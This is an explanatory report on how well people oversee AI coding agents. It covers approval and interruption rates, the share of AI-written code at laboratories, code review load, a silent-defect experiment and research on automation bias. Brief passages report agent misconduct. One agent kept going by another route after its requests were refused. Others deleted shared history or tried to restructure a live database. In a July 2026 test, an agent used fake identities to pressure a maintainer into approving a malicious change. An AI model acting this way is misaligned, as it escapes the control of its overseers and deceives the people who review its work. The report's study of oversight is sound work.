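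Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against automatic records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes, which supports the labels for the type of work but cannot confirm who made a decision. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, although both could make the same mistakes. Anthropic notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

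The study's largest gap is that it excludes non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity. Nobody gives new instructions during a non-interactive run, so including these runs would probably lower the human share of execution decisions. The effect on planning is harder to predict. Someone who writes detailed instructions for a nightly run may make most of the planning decisions in advance, while someone who writes "fix whatever is broken" leaves nearly all of them to the agent.

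### Longer runs, fewer approvals and more interruptions

The February study measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

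Turn duration then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and users returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Duration is also an ambiguous measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so the agent can take over more of the work while its turns get shorter.

Experience with the product made a clearer difference. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

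Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approval to monitoring. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and may be using their attention better. A programmer who no longer has to approve the agent's request to open a file has more time to consider whether it is fixing the right bug. The approvals lost to auto-approve may also have provided little oversight, since users accept about 93% of such requests.

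The same numbers also fit a decline in oversight. At an interruption rate of 9%, users let 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and many interruptions are not made to catch mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32), or roughly once every 350 actions at ten actions per turn.

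A low rate of intervention would be fine if Claude rarely needed correcting. Usage by Anthropic's own employees provides some evidence for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic presents this fall as a sign that people can safely give the agent more autonomy, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but together they show that the number of interventions cannot by itself measure the quality of oversight, since it can fall because the agent makes fewer errors or because people have stopped checking its work.

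The averages also do not show whether the people who interrupt most are the ones using auto-approve, or whether they do both in the same sessions. Users who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. To tell whether users are monitoring better or overseeing less, researchers would need to know how many errors occurred in auto-approved sessions and how many of those errors users stopped in time.

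Humans were also less involved in harder tasks. In the API sample, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true figures may be lower, since the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

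Claude sometimes stopped to let the user decide. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions help people keep making the planning decisions, but only when the agent recognises that it needs to ask.

### Three measures of automation

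AI laboratories report how much of their own software work AI does, but their figures measure different things. Code "written by AI" was produced by AI, work "led by AI" was directed by AI, and a change "merged without a human" joined the shared software without a person approving it first. The repair to the shop's postage code could fall under any combination of the three.

| How the repair came about | Written by AI | Led by AI | Merged without a human |
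|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer dictates each step, the agent writes the code and a colleague approves it | Yes | No | No |
| The agent finds the fault, plans and writes the repair, and a colleague approves it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent finds the fault and plans the repair, a programmer writes it by hand and a colleague approves it | No | Yes | No |
| A programmer writes the repair, and the system merges it once the tests pass | No | No | Yes |
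| The agent finds the fault, plans and writes the repair, and the system merges it once the tests pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, a company blog post by Google engineers Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), shows how much the measures can differ. The engineers set an agent to find and fix slow code in one of Google's open-source projects, which had nearly 800 source files and nearly 17,000 automated tests. The agent worked unattended for 11 hours. The engineers then reviewed its proposals, shipped two optimisations and rejected four. One result was that the software prepared long sessions about 40% faster.

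By the first measure, the agent's work that night was AI-written. Who led it is debatable, because the engineers picked the project and the goal and wrote the agent's rules, while the agent searched for the causes of the slowness. Nothing merged without human review, which changed most of the outcome. A company that counted only the AI-written code it shipped would miss the effect of that review, since the four rejected proposals would not be counted.

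### AI-written code at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Earlier figures don't show a clear trend. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at 80%, while a headline in The Decoder already put it at over 90%.

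State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a widely shared post that mistook a share of code for a share of engineers. The original finding was that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. A few engineers producing enormous amounts of code with agents could raise that share even if their colleagues didn't change how they work.

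AI's share of the code can also differ sharply from its share of the changes. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests. An agent writes one, which adds 9,000 lines of routine tests, and people write the other nine, at 100 lines each. AI has then written 91% of the lines and 10% of the changes. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that engineers who have AI write 90% of their code become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

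At Google, AI drafted about 75% of new code by the time of the company's Cloud Next 2026 conference, and engineers then approved it. The figure has since passed 75% of production code. Particle News, a news aggregator, noted that Google had not defined the original figure, which could refer to lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's 90% reflects more automation than Google's 75% or only a different way of counting.

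Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google's figure that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. Agents worked alone on the other 12% or so. This is a closer measure of who decides than the share of code that AI writes, which is far higher, but it still differs from the share merged without a human. An agent may complete a change alone and still need human approval, and a programmer may steer an agent closely and then let the system merge the result automatically.

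### Who leads the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building an AI model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing the model's training, and research, which involves deciding what to do. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its coding and still leave people in charge of the research.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share had been under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures.

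The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that the division of labour in the June study may already be out of date, at least inside a leading laboratory. An Anthropic experiment offers similar evidence by comparing how Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a planning decision, the kind that Claude Code users mostly made themselves.

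OpenAI's results are more uneven, as the subtitle of its *Research acceleration* (2026), "The jagged frontier", suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% is a success rate on a set of tasks, so it does not measure the share of OpenAI's research that agents carry out. A laboratory would also still need someone to check which tasks had succeeded.

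The laboratories also differ on whether this automation speeds up AI development. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

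METR's evaluators estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because it could help other AI developers move faster.

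### Review as the slowest step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why a laboratory can automate most of its coding and gain much less in speed. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose writing code takes half of an engineer's time and an agent makes it ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, the engineer's total output rises by a factor of only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If reviewing other people's code used to take a fifth of the engineer's time and is no faster than before, it now takes more than a third. The Decoder applies the law to Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck.

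The amount of code makes this worse. Infobae's account of the securities filing also says that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level. At the 2024 pace, reviewing all of it would take more than 45 hours for every hour spent on review in 2024, so engineers must be reading faster, reading less or leaving part of the review to other software.

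## Do people catch a coding agent's mistakes?

Claude Code users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic links the figure to approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. But a high approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests, because even careful readers would approve most of them if the agent rarely asked to do anything harmful.

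Three invented cases show how little we can learn from the approval rate. In each, an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user refuses 70. Some refusals prevent harm, and others happen for different reasons, such as the user preferring another approach.

| Case | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, attentive user | 10 | 9 | 61 | 1 |
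| Reliable agent, inattentive user | 10 | 1 | 69 | 9 |
| Unreliable agent, inattentive user | 100 | 10 | 60 | 90 |

Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many requests are harmful and what share of those the user refuses. Anthropic has some evidence on how many are harmful. Its incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted parts of a project's shared history, and another that tried to restructure a live database. To test an automatic filter, the company collected 52 real actions of this kind from its employees' sessions. It says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to record it.

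That suggests harmful requests are rare, but Anthropic does not say how many sessions it searched, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 52 actions. The collection also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it would omit any harmful request that a user approved and nobody noticed.

The overall approval rate doesn't show which requests people approve without reading. If 950 of 1,000 requests are to run a project's tests, a user could approve all of those at a glance and study the other 50. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

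In a simulation, researchers know which requests are harmful and can count how many people refuse. Salerno and colleagues summarise one in which 113 participants supervised a day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. This fits the fatigue explanation, although people may be less careful when nothing real is at stake.

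### An experiment with silent defects

Many of an agent's mistakes are in the code it hands over, where no permission request draws attention to them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find such mistakes. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Most were intermediate programmers, and the average age was 25.

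The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

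Participants readily noticed the visible failures, since a failed check kept them from finishing. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide whose work to recheck.

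More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects: beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but even the advanced group left about four in ten defects unresolved. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who often delegates work to an agent may be no better at checking it.

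Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap is probably time spent fixing the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have exposed the missed ones. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they did not. They may have been reading or thinking, which a keystroke log would record as inactivity.

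People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had resolved a defect, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they had succeeded.

A recent visible failure may also have made participants more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The first figure comes from only 12 people and the second from six, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The gap remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and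 after the visible failure in each round.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved the easiest one in 9 of 12 attempts and the hardest in 1 of 12. The functions were also much shorter than most real projects. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve more effort, but participants had good reason to be suspicious, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and they saw their results after the first three. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second.

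### How someone can test the code and miss the error

In the hardest task, the agent had to write a program that merges overlapping classes in the same room into one time slot, but keeps classes separate if one starts exactly when the other ends. The agent's program merged these back-to-back classes too, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". The times below are invented to show what a participant would have seen.

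| Classes entered in the test | Correct result | Faulty program's result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 |
| 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–12:00 | Two slots | Two slots |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 | Two slots | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |

A participant could try dozens of overlapping classes and dozens with a gap between them, and the program would be right every time, because the error appears only with back-to-back classes. Asking the agent to "check the code" might not help either, since it might run the same kinds of test.

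In the easiest task, the program had to add up each member's charges, and the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. After a €50 charge and a €50 refund, the balance should be zero, but the faulty program would show €50. Testing a refund is easier to think of, probably because the task description mentions refunds. Participants did far better on this task than on the timetable, even though they spent less time on it (6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.7), so time helped only if they spent it on the right test.

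Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 unresolved cases went wrong. In six, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they ran generic checks, such as rerunning the example that came with the task. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, the program's output showed the error, but they did not recognise it. In the last four, they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

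Most participants had therefore done some checking of their own before handing in faulty code. About 92% did so in each round, so more checking cannot explain the improvement in the second round. Instead, participants chose more relevant tests and interpreted the results better.

### What developers do at work

Two interview studies describe how developers oversee agents at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners a year later, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same habits.

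Developers do much of their oversight before the agent starts. They write standing instructions, list commands the agent must never run, or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. About half of the survey respondents said they set such limits in advance. The developers in the earlier study also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. One of them had learned not to let an agent work on a whole project unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

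Dhanorkar and colleagues found that participants rarely watched the agent while it worked. They suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so it was easier to look at the result. In the 2026 survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The two studies may not conflict, since a developer who steps in "when necessary" may do so rarely. Stepping in does not always work. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

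Most oversight came when developers reviewed the finished code, and how closely they looked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Reviewing was also repetitive, because when a developer asked the agent to fix one fault, it might change several other parts of the code, and the developer had to read everything again.

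Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to keep up. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Some accepted code once it passed its tests. Others skimmed the changes, the agent's summary or its reasoning for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

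The silent-defect experiment shows how these shortcuts can fail. The timetable program could have followed a sensible plan, passed its tests and looked fine to someone skimming it, despite its defect. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is even riskier, because the beginners in the experiment found the fewest defects. One developer proposed making people fully responsible for the tests, so that nobody would need to read the code. That could work if the tests covered every requirement, but someone would still have to think to test for back-to-back classes.

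Dhanorkar and colleagues still regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because developers who checked everything would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. Skimming is probably the right choice for a prototype that nobody depends on. In the 2026 survey, 70% said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, which is an efficient use of their attention.

Deadlines can override that judgment. One practitioner said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything." They would test that the result worked, then release it. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut back on reading the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Of the respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over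 time. People may not notice all of their own lapses, so the true shares who skim or approve by default could be higher.

Even a careful refusal may not keep an agent within its limits. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. An agent may properly look for an allowed alternative, but the interviewee could not tell whether this one was still respecting the limits.

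### Code review across a team

In many teams, a colleague reviews the pull request and may catch what the agent's user missed, if the colleague has time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

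By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

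The table below applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. It assumes that the shares and the growth cover roughly the same period.

| Type of human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. An approval without a comment, like an accepted permission request, doesn't show whether the person checked the work.

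Each AI-authored change also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the 2025 instruction, AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but did not need more rounds of revision. The delay could be because reviewers looked harder, queues were long, or AI-authored changes were more complex in ways the comparison missed.

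A much larger figure comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. According to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), the median review in Faros's data took 441.5% longer as teams adopted more AI, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros has a commercial interest in the subject. The figures also compare periods of low and high AI use, so they may partly reflect other changes in how the teams worked.

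### Review in open-source projects

By contrast, several studies of GitHub, where many open-source projects develop their software in public, have found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's. One of them, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), suggests that the agents' changes may be smaller and easier to assess. Speed also varies widely between agents. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot.

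A quick merge may also mean that nobody else checked the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found a recorded review for 12,975 of them. In 59% of those, all the reviewers were agents. People therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests, although the people who run the projects may have read some changes without leaving a comment.

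More recent data suggest that human review has recovered. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for changes written by people. The opposite happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, so growing use of agents does not always lead to less human review.

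Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer who requested the change counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, only the requesting developer examined the change. The comparable share for changes written by people was 22%. A developer who requests a change from an agent did not write the code and may spot the agent's errors, but may also share its misunderstanding of the task.

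The agent itself may also pressure reviewers. Out-Law News reported that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it.

### Errors that surface after the merge

If reviewers miss more errors in agents' code, projects should have to repair that code more often. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for such repairs in popular GitHub projects. For each merged pull request, they checked whether another pull request in the next 30 days fixed a problem it had introduced. Two people labelled a sample of the possible fixes, and an AI model labelled the rest. The model agreed with human judgments about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

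In the first half of 2025, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be small or quite large. Agents have improved since then, so the gap may be different now.

Some agents do better on other measures. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of 37,623 pull requests from about the same period, found that projects undid Codex's changes about half as often as people's. Agents' code was also less likely overall to contain signs of a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. Yet Codex's changes had the highest rate of later fixes among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared. A low rate of undone changes is compatible with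 a high rate of fixes, because a team may keep a useful change and repair its faults.

At the company where human review fell from 89% to 68%, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and He and colleagues found no rise in follow-up fixes. This is some of the best evidence for reviewing less. Perhaps the dropped human reviews would have caught few errors, or automated review caught those errors instead. But the company may have applied its AI label more often to safer changes, and the researchers could only roughly link fixes to earlier changes. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

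Counts of reverts and fixes also include only the errors that someone noticed. If the faulty timetable program had gone into use and nobody had complained about the merged classes, it would have counted as a success. The agent that made the original change also opened 70% of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified. Their data show who submitted each fix but not who found the fault, so a person may have spotted many of these errors and asked the agent to correct them.

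## Why is monitoring a machine harder than it looks?

Programmers in the silent-defect experiment left 61% of the defects in place, even though they were working on the code themselves and each task took only minutes. An overseer who monitors a system all day has less to do and more time for their attention to drift. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War and found several reasons why people do it badly.

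### Attention over a long watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research that followed. Mackworth later devised a laboratory version of the job. In this 1948 test, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, equal steps for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their performance declined after 30 minutes, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

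The double jumps were as large in the second hour as in the first, so the change was in the watchers. They may have become worse at telling a double jump from a normal one, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they may have wanted to be surer before they responded, which is a change in response bias. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that most vigilance studies cannot separate the two because they rely on the detection rate alone. An employer might correct a change in bias by encouraging overseers to report doubtful cases, but this would not restore lost sensitivity.

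A clerk who watches hundreds of good loan decisions and can veto the occasional bad one has much the same job as the radar operator.

### Errors that rarely occur

Rare errors are hard to find even at the start of a shift. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that appeared in only some displays. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

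Part of the effect may be reasonable. Suppose a shadow on a baggage scan is 20 times as likely when the bag contains a weapon as when it doesn't. The shadow makes a weapon 95% probable if half of all bags contain one, but only 17% probable if one bag in a hundred does. In the second case, a screener who opened every bag with that shadow would usually find nothing. People who expect few targets therefore demand stronger evidence, a change psychologists call a criterion shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of such shifts, notes that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

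Inattention also contributes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title indicates, the paper attributes missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

Reading a loan file or a code change differs from scanning a picture, so the share of rare errors that people miss there may not be exactly 30%. But the tendency to miss more errors when they are rarer is worrying for anyone who monitors AI, because every improvement in the system makes its errors rarer. A third of the tasks in the silent-defect experiment contained a defect, which is probably a much higher share than most overseers see.

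### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation complacency is the reduced checking of a system that has usually been reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and concludes that they overlap and that attention plays the central role.

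Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so it is not simply laziness. Someone who neglects a reliable system to finish other work is using time well until the system fails. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in both novices and experts, and bias in teams as well as individuals.

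Professional pilots made both kinds of error in flight simulators. They went wrong about 55% of the time when they could have caught the system's mistake by checking information in front of them, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026).

An experiment with mammograms shows how strong the effect can be in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

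Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The conditions were artificial, since no patient depended on the ratings and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The radiologists may have taken less care than they would with real patients, but the frequent errors also gave them more reason to be suspicious, so it is hard to know which way the conditions biased the result.

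In a smaller study of omission errors, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. An overseer who checks only what a system flags runs the same risk.

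The loss may even be larger for highly skilled people. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. An unaided expert finds many things that the aid misses, so has more to lose by relying on it.

Human advice can cause the same problem. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the AI with a confident colleague would not remove the bias, though the colleague could advise on far fewer cases.

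### Losing track of the situation

An overseer who notices that something is wrong still has to understand the situation well enough to act. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how automation affects it, using a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the program failed and people had to decide for themselves, those with low situation awareness took longer. How much control people had kept during the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost, which suggests that passively receiving information instead of using it is part of the problem.

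In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators in manually controlled factories might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information.

AI agents make monitoring even harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that following an agent means keeping up with its reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and its exchanges with other components. This material is long, appears quickly and may disappear, all while the user is trying to get their own work done. Drawing on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, the paper describes developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

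Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. Long before AI agents existed, people argued that automation makes its overseers less capable.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about automation in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She observed that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually includes dealing with the unexpected.

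Automation leaves the operator with two jobs, watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. But these skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator steps in.

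Knowledge fades too, and some people never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill someone had, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop one because AI did the work that would have taught it.

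A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors in less time, the operator cannot follow each step and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable, even though the company automated the decision because it did not consider human judgment good enough.

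She may have overstated this, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A shopkeeper who cannot repair the postage software can still see that a customer paid twice. Her argument applies best when checking a decision takes the same knowledge as making it, as when a clerk assesses whether an applicant's illness excuses a missed payment.

The operators also suffer. Bainbridge considered monitoring one of the worst types of job if the operator has lost the ability to take over, because it is very boring and carries great responsibility. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

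Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may require the most operator training. Operators get regular practice in controlling the process and thinking about it when a plant has frequent alarms, but they get none when the plant almost never needs them.

### Endoscopists working without their AI

Medicine offers a test of whether people lose skill when they work with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this rate at four Polish centres.

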